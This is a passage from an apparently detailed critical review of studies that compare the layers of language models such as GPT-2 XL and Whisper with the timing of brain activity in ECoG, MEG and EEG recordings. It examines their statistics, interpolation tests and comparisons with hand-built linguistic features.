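Other studies support the premise that in models of this type, information about the current word fades with depth while information about the next word builds up. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, cite earlier work showing both trends, and their own experiment also suggests that information about the current word fades. They trained a program to match half-second stretches of one reader's EEG to the embedding of the word on the screen. It identified words best with embeddings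 from the first or second layer of Llama 3.1, and got steadily worse from there to the last. Cheng and colleagues found that in all six of their language models, the next word became easier to predict at every layer, right up to the last.

Some arithmetic shows that the explanation also gives about the right timing. About 5,000 words in 30 minutes means that words begin 360 milliseconds apart on average. Suppose a brain region responds most strongly to each word 300 milliseconds after it begins. An embedding that contained only the current word would then predict activity best at a lag of +300. An embedding that contained only the previous word would do best at

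300 − 360 = −60 milliseconds

which is just before the current word begins. That is close to what the team saw in the IFG, where the early layers peaked near the start of the word. And since the curves are so broad, a layer containing some of each word needn't have two separate peaks. It could have one peak somewhere in between, which would slide from −60 towards +300 as the mixture changed. An orderly sequence of peaks could come out of nothing more than two words in changing proportions.

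Three of the study's results fit this simple version badly. First, the time between words is the same for every region, so the layers' peaks should be about equally spread everywhere, but the spread varied. In the temporal pole the peaks covered 500 milliseconds, well over the average gap between two words. Second, the mSTG also responds to every word and receives the previous one first, so it should show the order at least as clearly as the other regions, but it showed it less clearly. Third, the early layers should peak at about the same time whether the model guessed the next word correctly or not, because they would describe the previous word in both cases. In the IFG they peaked about 300 milliseconds later when the guess was wrong.

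These results are not decisive, because the mSTG does show some order when all words are included, and the words before a surprising word may differ in length and type from those before a predictable one, which would affect the timing. Still, they suggest that a changing mix of two words is not enough to explain everything, at least if every region responds to words in the same way.

The team itself concedes a related difficulty. Some layers predicted activity best before the word began. Goldstein and colleagues write that this could come from the brain anticipating the word or from leftover traces of earlier context, and that their method can't easily tell these apart. (Statistical links between neighbouring words may be enough to produce such early predictions, as Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset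 brain encoding*.)

### The interpolation test

To test the previous-word explanation, the team replaced the 46 layers between the first and the last with artificial ones. Each of these pseudo-layers was a straight-line blend of the two ends:

pseudo-layer(α) = (1 − α) · h(1) + α · h(48)

Here h(1) and h(48) are a word's embeddings at the first and last layers, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0.25, for example, the pseudo-layer is 75% first layer and 25% last layer. The team made about 1,000 pseudo-layers, drew 46 at random, sorted them by α and placed them between the two real layers. They then ran the encoding analysis on this artificial model and calculated its lag-layer correlation. They repeated this 10,000 times for each region and group of words.

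The real layers gave a higher correlation than the blends, and fewer than one artificial model in a hundred did as well (p < 0.01). The team concludes that the nonlinear steps inside GPT-2 XL capture something about the brain that a linear transition from one word to the next doesn't.

The blends' worse performance rules out the simplest form of the rival explanation. But the p-value shows only that they did worse than the real layers, so the blends may still have had some order. If they typically reached a correlation of 0.7 and the real layers reached 0.85, most of the order would still come from the first and last layers.

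The bigger problem is that a high correlation doesn't show that the peak lag increases evenly from layer to layer. Consider a hypothetical model with one abrupt switch, where layers 1 to 24 contain only the previous word and all peak at −60 milliseconds, while layers 25 to 48 contain only the next word and all peak at +300. Its lag-layer correlation is 0.87, slightly higher than the real figure for the IFG. The correlation also depends heavily on where the switch happens. If it comes after layer 5 instead, with the same two peak lags, the correlation drops to 0.53.

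(The real layers of GPT-2 XL don't simply switch once, since layers 5, 25 and 45 had three different peaks in the IFG. The example only shows how much the correlation depends on the location of the change.)

In a straight-line blend, the point where the last layer begins to outweigh the first depends on the size of the numbers in each. Every layer of GPT-2 XL adds to the embedding, so the numbers in the last layer may be much larger than those in the first. If they were ten times as large, the last layer would contribute half of the blend at α = 1/11, and in an evenly spaced set only the first five of the 48 layers would come before that point. Nearly all the pseudo-layers would then resemble the last layer and peak at about the same time, so their lag-layer correlation would be low for a reason unrelated to the brain. Rescaling the two embeddings to the same size before blending would avoid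 this, but the paper describes no such step.

So a linear blend is too weak a comparison to settle the question. Information about the previous word may fade and information about the next word may build up at an uneven pace across the layers, and the intermediate layers may store both in forms that neither the first nor the last layer contains. A stricter test would measure how well the embedding at each layer of GPT-2 XL identifies the previous word and the next word, build pseudo-layers with the same proportions, and check whether the real layers still outperform them.

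Another option is to include static embeddings of both words in the regression, so that the test measures only what the layers add. If the layers' peaks still moved later with depth, that would be strong evidence against the previous-word explanation.

### Removing what the layers share with the best one

A different worry is that early and late layers might predict brain activity only because they resemble the best layer. Their peaks would then be distorted copies of a single peak. To check this, the team took each word's embedding at a given layer and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as that word's embedding at the best layer:

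h′(n) = h(n) − [h(n) · h\* / (h\* · h\*)] h\*

where h\* is the embedding at the best layer and the dots stand for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. They then fitted the encoding models again with h′. In the IFG the remaining parts still predicted brain activity, and their peaks still came in order of depth.

The procedure doesn't fully support Goldstein and colleagues' conclusion that the early and late layers predict activity because each contains unique information. It removes only one direction out of 1,600, and a different one for every word, so information about h\* can remain. If each embedding had only two numbers, it would be an arrow on a flat page, and the subtraction would leave an arrow at right angles to h\*. That arrow would be enough to identify the line h\* lay along, so much of the information about h\* would still be there, in a different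 form, for a regression to use. With 1,600 numbers, the remainder contains less information about h\*, but it may still contain some.

The team also checked the removal by applying it to the best layer itself. This check can't fail, whatever happens at the other layers, because subtracting an embedding from itself leaves only zeros.

A stricter version would fit one regression with the best layer alone and another with the best layer plus layer n, and count only the improvement. That would show what layer n adds across all the words, which bears on whether the layers are redundant. It would not test the previous-word explanation, because early layers could differ from layer 22 by containing more of the previous word.

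The order also stayed the same after refitting the principal components without the test words and after changing the width of the smoothing window. But these checks all kept 50 components per layer, so they can't show whether keeping more components would move the peaks.

### Why 48 layers are not 48 observations

The chance of a correlation as high as the IFG's 0.85 is less than one in a trillion by the usual formula. The team also estimated this chance by randomly reassigning the layer numbers to the 48 peak lags 100,000 times and recalculating the correlation each time. Fewer than ten of the shuffled correlations were as high as the real one.

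Both calculations treat the layers as separate pieces of evidence, although neighbouring layers are nearly the same. If layer 20 peaks late because of some accident in the recordings, layer 21 will probably peak late too. The peak lags will therefore almost always form a fairly smooth line, and smooth lines often correlate strongly with anything that rises steadily. Even a value that moves one step up or down at random at each layer will often correlate with the layer number at 0.6 or more, positively or negatively. Shuffling removes this smoothness, so it compares the real sequence with jagged ones that no language model would produce.

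If the 48 layers contain only as much independent evidence as six separate points, a correlation of 0.85 has a p-value of about 0.03. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but far above one in a trillion. Nobody knows how many independent points GPT-2 XL's layers amount to. The number probably differs between brain regions, since it depends on noise in the recordings as much as on the model.

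The mSTG result shows that these p-values are not very reliable. For the same correlation of −0.24, the formula gave a p-value of 0.09 and the shuffling gave one below 0.02, although the two methods should roughly agree. With a threshold of 0.05, the second p-value would mean that deeper layers peak significantly *earlier* in the mSTG, but the team sensibly did not conclude this.

Marquardt and colleagues handled the same problem differently. They point out that neighbouring layers are so similar that any real effect should change smoothly with depth, and they judged their pattern mainly by whether it recurred in five separate fits with different test passages. For the Goldstein study, the corresponding test is whether the order recurs across electrodes and people.

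### The mixed model, and what seven patients can show

The team addressed that question with a linear mixed model. Instead of averaging a region's electrodes first, they found the peak lag of every layer at every electrode. With 93 electrodes and 48 layers, that makes 4,464 peak lags. The statistical model describes each of them as

lag = base + (slope × layer) + region + electrode's deviation + patient's deviation + noise

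The slope is the number of milliseconds the peak moves with each further layer. The analysis allows the starting point and the slope to differ between electrodes and between patients. A common slope counts as significant only if it is large compared with these differences. In the 2023 preprint, Goldstein and colleagues allowed only for differences between electrodes. In the final paper, they also allowed for differences between patients, and every main effect was significant at p < 0.001.

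The comparison of slopes across electrodes is the most convincing statistical result in the study. It largely deals with the similarity of neighbouring layers, because each electrode contributes only one slope, even if the 48 layers are nearly identical. It also shows that the order isn't a product of averaging, or of one patient with many electrodes.

However, the formula contains a single slope for all four regions. It allows a region to have later peaks overall, but not a steeper sequence than another region, although steeper sequences further from the auditory cortex are one of the study's main findings. The significant slope is therefore an average over 93 electrodes, half of them in the IFG. It doesn't establish that the order in the temporal pole, which has six electrodes, would reappear in other people, or that their sequences would also be steeper further from the auditory cortex.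 The team could have tested this by adding an interaction term, which lets the slope differ between regions.

Seven patients is also a small sample for estimating how much people differ. If each person's slope were equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that all seven would be positive is 1 in 128, or about 0.008. A test that used only the direction of the slopes could not give a lower p-value. To get below 0.001, the mixed model has to rely on the sizes of the slopes and on the assumption that they follow a bell curve across people, which nobody can verify with seven patients.

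Results may vary considerably between participants. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) fitted similar encoding models to MEG and ECoG recordings, and the ECoG results varied more between participants than the MEG results did. Surgeons place electrodes differently in every patient, so part of this variation may reflect electrode placement rather than differences in how the brains work.

The mixed model also can't be used to tell which of the two explanations of the order is right. All the patients heard the same words in the same sequence, and the embeddings were the same for everyone. If the peaks move because early layers contain information about the previous word and late layers about the next one, they will move in every patient, and the common slope will be just as significant.

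## Comparison with hand-built linguistic features and designed sentences

Goldstein's team also ran the timing analysis on features from classical linguistics, which describes language as separate levels of sound, word structure, sentence structure and meaning. This comparison is relevant to HealthDay's claim that the findings challenge theories based on rules and fixed symbols. Goldstein and colleagues write that their study suggests a "paradigm shift" from symbolic representations to contextual embeddings and statistical models.

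### Four levels of linguistics as numbers

An encoding model needs a list of numbers for every word, so the team had to turn each level of linguistic description into such a list.

| Level | What the numbers describe | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 33 yes/no properties for each of up to 17 sounds | 561 |
| Morphemes | which of the story's 1,042 morphemes fills each of up to 6 positions | 6,252 |
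| Syntax | the word classes of the word and of three related words | 212 |
| Semantics | numbers from inside a small neural network | 96 |

The properties of a phoneme include whether the vocal cords vibrate and where in the mouth the sound is made. "Monkey" has five phonemes, so 12 of its 17 slots contain only zeros. The morpheme list is almost entirely zeros, with a 1 for each morpheme in the word.

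For syntax, the team used spaCy, an open-source program that gives each word a broad class such as "noun" and a finer tag, and works out which words depend on which. They recorded the class and tag of the word itself, the word it depends on, and its leftmost and rightmost dependents. With 17 classes and 36 tags, that makes 4 × (17 + 36) = 212 numbers. The semantic numbers also come from spaCy, from a neural network its developers trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations.

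The team used PCA to reduce every list to 50 numbers and fitted encoding models as before. The hand-built features predicted brain activity, but less well than the language models, and their peaks had no reliable order in time.

The hand-built features had one advantage in this comparison, because they describe the word the patient heard, while GPT-2 XL's embeddings come only from the words before it. The syntactic features can even draw on later words, since a word often depends on one that follows it. So the hand-built features' weaker predictions can't be explained by their having less information about the current word.

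Reducing the features to 50 numbers probably lost more information about some features than others, though. A yes/no feature that is 1 for a fraction p of the words has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a morpheme in a tenth of the words and about 0.0002 for one that occurs once in 4,744 words. Because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, the 50 numbers mostly describe the most common morphemes and leave out nearly everything that distinguishes rarer words.

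The main text also describes no model that combines the four levels, although a single layer of GPT-2 XL can contain information about all of them. A fairer test of classical linguistics would use the features from all four levels in one regression.

### An order over four points

The paper calls the result "a 4-level hierarchy" and reports that the timing did not match the brain's (p > 0.1), but gives no correlation in the main text. If the team calculated the lag-layer correlation as it did for the language models, with one point per level, it had four points instead of 48.

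Four points are too few for such a test. Under the usual assumptions, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely to arise by chance with four points, so the two-sided p-value is simply

p = 1 − |r|

With only four levels, the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A p-value above 0.1 could come from any correlation between −0.9 and 0.9. GPT-2 XL's own correlation in the IFG, 0.85, would have a p-value of 0.15 if it came from four layers, and its correlations of 0.92 and 0.93 in the aSTG and temporal pole would also miss the threshold. Shuffling the levels wouldn't help much, because four levels have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect sequence would occur by chance one time in 24.

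The team therefore found no order, but its test could hardly have detected one. The team could have used the 93 electrodes separately, as in its mixed model, which would give 372 peak lags. It could also have picked four layers of GPT-2 XL and checked how often they show an order that the four linguistic levels don't.

It's also unclear whether classical linguistics predicts an order here. The phoneme list covers every sound in a word, including the last, which a listener may hear 300 milliseconds after the first. So there is little reason to expect the list to predict brain activity best at an early moment.

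The comparison doesn't rule out the previous-word explanation from the last section either. All four hand-built lists mainly describe the current word, so if the order of GPT-2 XL's peaks came only from the shift between two words, the lists would show no order, and the team found none.

### How much better hand-built features can get

Goldstein and colleagues concede that there are many other ways to put phonemes, morphemes and syntax into numbers, and that some might even do better than the language models. (Anyone who tries this with the released data should also consult the *Author Correction* by Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2026), published on 17 April.)

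*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that this concession matters. In the study, an AI agent wrote features in code, tested them on brain recordings and revised them over hundreds of rounds. The agent was not allowed to train a network, so every feature has a formula that a person can read. One test used electrode recordings from a patient who heard ordinary speech and other sounds over several days. On the electrodes where the comparison was hardest, the average correlation rose from 0.039 with the agent's first features to 0.074 with its final ones, compared with 0.082 for Whisper, a speech-recognition network from OpenAI.

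More work on the hand-built features thus nearly doubled their score, with the same patient and type of regression. These features were acoustic, so we can infer little about grammar from the result. But Mehta and colleagues also found that readable features of word meaning could match GPT-2 XL in fMRI recordings of one person listening to stories.

At one point in that fMRI test, the agent's score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, well above GPT-2 XL's 0.079, but the new features encoded only each word's position in the story. The signal drifted at the beginning and end of every scan, and the features followed that drift. Mehta and colleagues removed the ends of the scans before making the final comparison. If the model had been harder to interpret, they might have mistaken the jump for a discovery about language.

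### Symbols and Whisper in everyday conversation

The strongest case against symbolic features comes from a much larger set of recordings, described in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis* (2025). Goldstein and several of the same colleagues recorded four epilepsy patients talking with family, friends and staff during their hospital stay. The recordings contain about 50 hours of speech the patients heard and another 50 hours they spoke, 520,209 words in all.

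The team took embeddings from Whisper, which has one part that processes sound and another that produces text. They call the embeddings from the top of the first part "speech embeddings" and those from the second part "language embeddings". In conversations not used to fit the regression, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity reached 0.5 at the best electrodes.

The team described each word with two lists of yes/no features. The speech list had 60 features, covering phonemes and where and how the mouth produces them. The language list had 137, covering parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, prefixes, suffixes and very common words. Whisper's embeddings predicted brain activity better than these lists in the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG) and the superior temporal gyrus. Adding the lists to the embeddings improved the predictions very little.

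The team thinks Whisper may match the brain either because the regression translates between two different codes or because the brain and the model share computational principles. They cite the poor performance of the symbolic features as an argument for shared principles.

But another of their results weakens that argument. A simple classifier could identify a word's first phoneme from the speech embeddings about 54% of the time, compared with 4% by guessing. It could identify the part of speech from the language embeddings 67% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Whisper learned these categories from recordings and transcripts. If a patch of cortex responded only to phonemes, Whisper's embeddings would therefore still predict its activity fairly well, leaving less for a list of phonemes to add. So the small improvement from symbolic features doesn't show whether the brain uses such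 categories.

The study also provides evidence about the sequence from sound to meaning that much of the press coverage described. Whisper receives audio, so it can represent sound in a way that GPT-2 XL can't. While patients listened, speech embeddings predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus best at 54 milliseconds after a word began, on average, and language embeddings predicted activity in the IFG best at 247 milliseconds. When patients spoke, the order was reversed. Language embeddings predicted activity in the IFG best about 500 milliseconds before a word, and speech embeddings predicted activity in areas that control movement best about 200 milliseconds before it.

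This supports a path from sound to language during listening better than the podcast results do. But the difference is between two brain regions and two parts of a model, so it doesn't show that successive layers match successive moments within one region, which is the central claim of the podcast study.

### The overlap measured from the other side

In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a neural network's success simpler features could account for. They posted the study in July 2025, and *PLOS Computational Biology* published it on 30 October 2026. It uses the public recordings of "Monkey in the Middle", so its patients are largely the same as those in the Goldstein study.

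The calculation rests on R², the share of the variation in brain activity that a regression explains. For two sets of features, A and B, the researchers fit one regression with each set and one with both:

unique to A = R²(A with B) − R²(B)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A with B)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network explains 10% of the variation, hand-built features explain 8%, and the two together explain 10.5%. The shared part is then 7.5%. One could report that the hand-built features contribute almost nothing, because they add only 0.5 percentage points to the network, or that they account for 75% of what the network explains. The conversation study and the *PLOS* study can reach results that sound contradictory in the same way.

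Shimizu and colleagues compared three speech networks, Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, with six sets of features:

- the energy of the sound at different frequencies
- how that energy changes over time and frequency
- whether anyone is speaking
- phonemes
- parts of speech and grammatical dependencies
- answers to 56 yes/no questions about meaning

These features accounted for more than 95% of the variation that the networks' earliest layers explained, and more than 75% of what the latest layers explained. The remainder grew steadily with depth in most cases and was largest in the superior temporal gyrus and the IFG. The deep layers therefore contain information about the activity of language areas that nobody has yet described in simple terms.

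Combining the hand-built features with the best layer of Whisper raised the average correlation from 0.073 to 0.085, and the other two networks improved by similar amounts. The averages are low because most of the 1,268 electrodes were outside the areas that respond to speech. Adding another layer or a second network helped much less than adding the hand-built features. The networks' later layers had lost some fine acoustic detail, and the networks captured only about 40% of the distinctive contribution of the meaning questions in part of the IFG.

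These features are not a return to a grammar of rules and symbols. Several of the six sets describe sound, and marking whether someone is speaking involves little linguistic theory. GPT-4, another large language model, produced the features about meaning by answering questions such as whether a sentence describes a physical action. A person can read these features, but some still depend on a trained network.

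The study by Shimizu and colleagues can't settle the question of timing, because its brain signal has only one value every 250 milliseconds. Its networks also process sound rather than text, though the paper cites a similar result for GPT-2 XL, in which word rate and position accounted for most of the model's match with the brain. Shimizu and colleagues stress that shared variation is only a correlation. A network and a set of features can predict the same activity even if the network never computes those features and the brain represents them in another form.

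### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

In natural speech, the words in a sentence usually indicate much of its meaning, so a model can predict brain activity quite well without representing who did what to whom. In *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote sentences that separate which words appear from who did what to whom.

One of their sentences is "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". In a swapped version, the director does the bringing and the cameraman is brought, so the event is different even though the words are nearly the same. Other versions replace the subject, verb or object, or add details such as a time or place, which changes the words more than the event. The full set has 108 sentences in six groups of 18, and sentences in the same group share most of their vocabulary.

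Thirty people read every sentence four times in a powerful fMRI scanner. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's representations of the two sentences were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities, controlling for sentence length. Unlike an encoding model, this method doesn't involve fitting weights.

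They compared four main ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averages static embeddings of the sentence's words and ignores their order. The second uses embeddings from five transformers, the type of network that includes GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. The third, a graph model, records the relations between the participants in an event. The fourth, a hybrid model, sorts the words into roles such as agent (who acts) and patient (who is acted on), then compares static embeddings role by role.

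Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with activity in the language network. That is a low bar, because most pairs have different words. The results for the 918 pairs within groups were very different:

| Representation | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
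| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid of roles and word embeddings | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The word average has a negative correlation because it represents swapped sentences as almost identical, while the brain patterns for them were relatively dissimilar. The transformers' representations of these sentences were also too similar, but to a smaller degree. The difference between the transformers and the hybrid was significant (p < 0.0001). The researchers had predicted the order of the word average, transformers and hybrid before collecting the data.

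Models that compared only the sentences' syntactic trees also had low correlations with brain activity, since a swapped sentence can have the same tree as the original. The graph model did well with one measure of the similarity between graphs but poorly with another. As in the podcast study, a poor score for one implementation is weak evidence against the theory behind it.

The best correlation in these results is only 0.070, which is a reason for caution. People's own ratings of sentence similarity also had a near-zero correlation with brain activity, which makes it harder to say what the brain patterns represent. The graph model's best match was in the visual cortex, where one would expect little information about agents and patients. The researchers found the same ranking of models when they controlled for activity in the visual cortex, so the look of the sentences can't easily explain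 the ranking. In their published assessment, *eLife*'s editors call the evidence solid but note that the sentences are highly controlled and that some analyses could be more thorough.

Language models can still contain information about who did what. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences, its ratings for the 918 pairs had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than that of any of the four models. The network has the information, but it makes up too little of the embedding to dominate a comparison that weights all the numbers equally. A regression can give this information more weight, so GPT-2 XL's success in the podcast study is compatible with the transformers' failure here.

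### What a test of rules would need

The syntax list in the Goldstein study could not distinguish Fodor's sentences "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". They have the same word classes in the same places and the same dependencies, so all 212 numbers are identical at every position. A theory of grammar also has to explain how a listener combines words into phrases and assigns them roles, and labels on single words leave most of that out.

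The podcast and conversation recordings both count against the simple view that a fixed set of labels for each word is enough to account for activity in language areas. They don't count against the broader idea that the brain builds structured representations of sentences, which Fodor and colleagues' results favour. But their best model doesn't show that rules alone are enough, since it uses embeddings learned from data and relies on GPT-4 to assign the roles.

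*Linguistics and human brain*, a review of the field by Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), describes what evidence would support generative grammar, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded. Measures of hierarchical structure would have to explain brain activity beyond what the predictability and meaning of the words explain. For example, one could count the phrases that are still incomplete at each word of the podcast and add that count to a regression with GPT-2 XL's embeddings.

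If it improved the predictions, that would be good evidence for structure, but if it didn't, the embeddings might already contain the same information, as Whisper's contain phonemes. Designed sentences avoid this problem because rival theories predict different similarities for them. The fMRI study used a single three-second window for each sentence, so it couldn't measure how brain activity changed from word to word. Playing such sentences to patients with electrodes would show when the brain begins to distinguish the director who brings from the director who waits, and whether any layer of a language model makes the same distinction at a matching point in its sequence.

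## Recordings from outside the skull

Goldstein's team had half an hour of speech and seven patients with electrodes in the relevant brain areas. MEG needs no surgery, so healthy volunteers can come back for many hours of listening. A large MEG study found the same order of layers over time as Goldstein's study, in many more models. Results from EEG, which is cheaper and noisier, are much less clear.

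### Ten hours of audiobooks

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues compared 22 models with public MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. The team, from Meta and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025. They credit early reports of a match in time to Caucheteux and King's *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022) and the first Goldstein preprint. They asked which properties of a model the match depends on.

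Nine models form the core of the study: six fairly recent transformers, GPT-2 XL, and two models with a different design, Mamba and RecurrentGemma. Eight more, the Pythia family, differ from one another only in size. The remaining five are three models that process text or sound in both directions and two very large transformers. (The abstract that Raugel and colleagues published in the conference proceedings mentions only 17 models, which is the number without those five.)

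Raugel and colleagues kept the slow part of the MEG signal, below 20 cycles per second, and reduced it to 30 samples per second. Goldstein's team had used only fluctuations above 70 cycles per second, so the two studies' frequency ranges do not overlap. Raugel's team took nine layers from each model, evenly spaced between 10% and 90% of its depth. They gave the models 50 words of context in most analyses and used PCA to shorten each embedding to 50 numbers, as Goldstein's team had done.

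The regression runs in the opposite direction, from the brain to the model:

zⱼ(w, n) ≈ v₁m₁(w, t) + v₂m₂(w, t) + … + vₛmₛ(w, t)

Here zⱼ is one of the 50 numbers for word w at layer n, and the m's are the readings of the s MEG sensors at time t relative to the start of the word. The v's are the weights, and the fitting method penalizes large ones. The team scored the model by the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out words, as Goldstein's team did.

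When a regression predicts brain activity, anything in the recording that the model can't explain, including noise, lowers its score. A regression that predicts the embedding can combine sensors to cancel some of the noise, but its score is lowered by anything in the embedding that can't be recovered from the recording.

| | Goldstein and colleagues | Raugel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7 patients with electrodes in the four regions | 3 healthy volunteers |
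| Speech | 30 minutes | 10 hours per person |
| Signal | high-gamma band, region by region | slow magnetic fields, all sensors together |
| The regression predicts | brain activity | the embedding |
| Layers | all 48 (GPT-2 XL) or 32 (Llama 2) | 9 per model |
| Words in the main analysis | those GPT-2 XL predicted correctly | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs |
| Peak of a layer | the lag with the highest score | the average of all times with at least 95% of the highest score |

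Because the MEG analysis uses all the sensors together, it can't confirm the order that Goldstein and colleagues reported within individual regions. Suppose the temporal lobe responds first, with activity that resembles the early layers, and the frontal lobe responds later, with activity that resembles the deep ones. The analysis would then show the layers peaking in order even if no single region went through the sequence.

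### An order in nearly every left-to-right model

Raugel and colleagues report an average correlation between lag and layer, which they call a temporal score, of 0.99 for the nine core models. GPT-2 XL had the lowest score, at 0.85. The 0.99 must come from averaging the models' peak times first and then correlating those averages with depth, because if it were the mean of nine correlations, the other eight would have to average more than 1. Averaging removes much of the noise in the individual peaks, so 0.99 overstates how closely peak time follows depth in a typical model. Still, the correlation was significant for all nine models, and the pattern held when the team included all the words instead of only content words.

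A correlation across nine layers is less precise than one across 48, but the team avoided counting near-identical neighbouring layers as separate evidence. With nine independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual level. The nine layers are still not independent, so the required correlation is probably higher.

A transformer's self-attention can use every earlier word in the context. Mamba instead keeps a summary of fixed size, which it updates with each word, and RecurrentGemma relies largely on the same idea. Raugel and colleagues think a brain is more likely to work with this kind of summary than with a store of every past word. Both models showed the order, so it doesn't depend on self-attention over every earlier word.

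Goldstein and colleagues had speculated that a patch of cortex resembles a recurrent network, which runs the same circuit repeatedly over time instead of passing information through a stack of layers. The Mamba result doesn't test that idea, because Mamba is recurrent from one word to the next but also has a stack of layers for each word, and the analysis compares those layers with time.

Untrained models with random weights showed no order, so stacking layers is not enough to produce it. But these models also predicted very poorly, and a nearly flat curve has no meaningful peak, so their lack of order is little evidence of anything beyond the poor fit.

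### One word or the next

A rival explanation of the podcast result is that the layers' peaks move later only because the embeddings shift from one word to the next. Whether this could also explain the MEG result depends on where in the text Raugel and colleagues read the embeddings, which they don't state. Their test without context suggests that they used the position of the word itself, because the model's input in that condition was a single word. If they had used the position before, as Goldstein's team did, the input would have been the preceding word, and "without context" would be an odd description.

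If so, the early layers for "monkey" mostly describe "monkey", and the late layers predict the word after it. Goldstein's team paired "monkey" with the embedding that Raugel's team would pair with "one", the word before. The two studies therefore measure time from different starting points. Words in the podcast begin about 360 milliseconds apart, so adding that amount to the electrode results puts them on the MEG study's time scale. The early layers in the IFG, which peaked near the start of a word, would then peak around 360 milliseconds. That agrees well with the MEG scores, which rise around 400 milliseconds after a word begins.

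Using the word itself doesn't remove the rival explanation, however. The recordings contain about 270,000 words, which suggests 90,000 for each listener, or one every 400 milliseconds. If the brain's response to a word is strongest 400 milliseconds after it begins, information about the current word should predict best at +400, and information about the next word at

400 + 400 = +800 milliseconds

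As in the podcast, a changing mixture of the two could then make the peaks come later in deeper layers. The MEG results make the order more credible, but they don't establish what causes it, because Raugel and colleagues report no test like Goldstein's interpolation test.

The team tested whether the order depends on how predictable a word is. They sorted the words by the probability Llama 3 gave them and compared the top and bottom quarters. The lag-layer correlation was 0.92 for the most expected words and 0.83 for the most surprising. The difference in peak times between the two groups did not change reliably with depth (p = 0.61), and a repeat with 19 layers gave the same result. The team concludes that predictability alone can't explain the order.

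With so few layers, the test could easily have missed a difference. If the nine points were independent, a correlation of 0.83 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.96. The sorting is also a problem if the embeddings come from the word itself, because the late layers are then predicting the *next* word, and whether the current word was a surprise doesn't measure how good that prediction is. To test the role of prediction, the team would have to sort the words by how predictable the following word is.

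The ten-hour recordings would allow a more direct test, because the time between words varies widely in natural speech. One could group the words by how soon the next one begins. If the late layers peak late because they contain information about the next word, their peaks should shift by about as much as the start of that word does. If they peak late because the brain takes that long to work on the current word, the peaks should stay roughly where they are.

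### Reading direction, context and size

BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Wav2vec 2.0 also uses information from both directions, but it processes sound instead of text. All three predicted the brain recordings about as well as the left-to-right models did, but their lag-layer correlations were much lower and not significant. Raugel and colleagues note that left-to-right models are closer to the brain, which also has no access to words that haven't been spoken yet.

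This is probably the most informative result in the study, but it fits the rival explanation just as well. BERT's last layers are trained to identify the word at the current position, not the next one. Its embeddings therefore don't shift from one word to the next across the layers, so there is no reason to expect the peaks to move. BERT's layers also contain information about later words from early on, which could obscure any order that exists. Testing a left-to-right model trained on something other than next-word prediction would help separate the explanations. Raugel and colleagues leave open whether the match comes from next-word prediction or from the structure of language.

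The team varied the amount of text given to one model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, from 1 to 1,000 words. The lag-layer correlation rose from 0.19, which is not significant, to 0.93, with most of the increase in the first 50 words. Mamba showed a similar trend. So the order appears only when the model can relate a word to what came before. But a model given only one word also has very little information for predicting the next, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

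In the Pythia family, the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest model (14 million parameters) to 0.96 in the largest (12 billion). The increase slowed as the models grew, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did little better than Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The comparison slightly disadvantages the smallest Pythia model because it has only six layers, so the nine sampled depths can't all be different layers.

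Larger models and longer contexts also raised the scores, which measure how well the regression worked. Across models and context lengths, the score of a model's best layer correlated with its lag-layer correlation at 0.54. Raugel and colleagues suggest that models fit the brain better when they go through similar steps in a similar order. Alternatively, better scores may produce clearer peaks, which are easier to put in order. A small model might follow the same sequence as a large one, but the measurement could be too noisy to show it.

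Noise can't explain the weak order in models that use both directions, since their scores were comparable. To check whether it explains the effects of size and context, one could add noise to the large models' embeddings until they scored no better than the small ones. If the order survived, noise would not explain the difference between large and small models.

The team also asked whether the order depends only on how well a model predicts the next word. As the context grew, models with better next-word predictions had a stronger order (p = 0.01), but the link was not significant in the Pythia family. This is some evidence against the idea that better prediction alone produces a stronger order, although eight models is a small sample.

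The other obvious weakness is that the study had only three listeners. Raugel and colleagues averaged over them to reduce noise and could not calculate error bars across people, though they found similar patterns in each listener separately. But if the order were equally likely to run forwards or backwards in each person, it would still run forwards in all three one time in eight. Ten hours of recording makes each listener's result more precise but does not show how much people differ. The team also planned to release its code but had not done so when the paper appeared, because the code was part of an internal Meta codebase.

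### What EEG studies found

Two conference papers from 2024 had already used EEG to look for differences in timing. In both, 33 people listened to about 12 minutes of an audiobook. One used the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and the other apparently used the same recordings. Both teams used the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers.

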